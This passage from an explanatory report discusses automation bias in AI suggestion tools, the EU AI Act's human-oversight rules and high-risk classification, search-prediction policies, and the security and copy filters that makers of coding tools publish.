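This is a serious problem for judging a single decision but less so for testing a system, because researchers can randomly vary the AI's advice and measure how far decisions follow it, even where no answer is clearly right. Such a test measures behaviour, but the Act requires awareness, and an overseer could pass a quiz about automation bias and still approve nearly everything. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted most of the flawed ones despite an on-screen warning. Warnings about a slanted autocomplete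 tool also didn't reduce its effect on opinions.

Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself instead of only requiring awareness. They also propose that the AI Act's technical standards refer to current research on this bias. Most of those standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard, on quality management.

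The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, providers have no duty under the Act to make overseers aware of the bias.

### Which suggestion tools count as high-risk

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use can be on a list that includes employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary.

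According to the law firm Freshfields, draft European Commission guidelines base a system's risk class under the EU AI Act on its intended purpose, which human oversight does not change. A tool that suggests which job applicants to reject is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter has to confirm each suggestion. The Act makes narrow exceptions, such as for a tool that only improves work a person has already completed. A tool that corrects the grammar of a recruiter's finished letter could qualify, as long as it doesn't materially influence the hiring decision.

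Ordinary code completion and email autocomplete are not on the list. A programmer can use a completion tool to write software for screening job applicants. That software may be high-risk, but this doesn't by itself make the completion tool high-risk. Article 14 would therefore not apply to most of the coding tools in the experiments, even if their users often accept insecure code. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a design likely to cause automation bias is not itself a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

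General writing assistants are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An assistant could therefore be high-risk if it is advertised for "any kind of writing" and the advertising includes a sample assessment of a job candidate, while one sold only for completing code probably would not be. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

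### Search suggestions

Search engines also complete what people type. In its first codes of practice under the UK's Online Safety Act, published in December 2024, the communications regulator Ofcom recommended that large general search services let users report these predictive suggestions. If a reported suggestion poses a clear and logical risk of leading people to illegal content, the service should stop showing it to anyone.

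This measure can address exposure harm, which acceptance rates miss, because it doesn't depend on how many people select the suggestion. However, someone has to notice the problem and report it, which is more likely when a suggestion names an illegal product than when a slight slant is spread over thousands of harmless-looking suggestions.

Google's policy on search predictions bars several categories of content even when it is legal, including hateful, sexually explicit and dangerous predictions. Google removes predictions that its automatic filters miss when it learns of them. In 2020 it said it would also remove predictions that could be read as claims for or against a candidate or political party. As with pronouns in Gmail, Google blocks the whole category so it doesn't have to decide which political claims are fair. People can still type the full search themselves, so a missing prediction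 restricts them less than a missing search result would.

### What makers of coding tools publish

No comparable rule covers insecure code suggestions, so users depend largely on measures that the makers choose, such as GitHub's security filter for Copilot. Judging that filter takes more than a description of it, because its value depends on how much insecure code it misses. In the replication of the 2021 benchmark, many suggestions in the SQL injection scenarios were still vulnerable with the filter in place.

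GitHub also offers a filter for copied code. It compares a suggestion and some of the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and can block a match. The filter addresses copyright more than security, since it lets unsafe code through if the wording is new and can block safe code that many projects share.

GitHub's terms for Copilot have made users responsible for any suggestions they include in their code, but being responsible for the code doesn't give users the knowledge to check it. None of the professionals studied by Mousavi and colleagues checked the server's name, with or without Copilot, so the terms can assign users a check that many programmers would not make.

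Developers of language models also publish *system cards*, reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported how often the model responded harmlessly to requests that broke its usage policy. This rate is measured per output, without a user who selects among the answers. It suits requests for dangerous instructions, where the answer can do harm as soon as someone reads it. For insecure code, a maker would also have to report how often users accept flawed suggestions and how often they accept sound ones.
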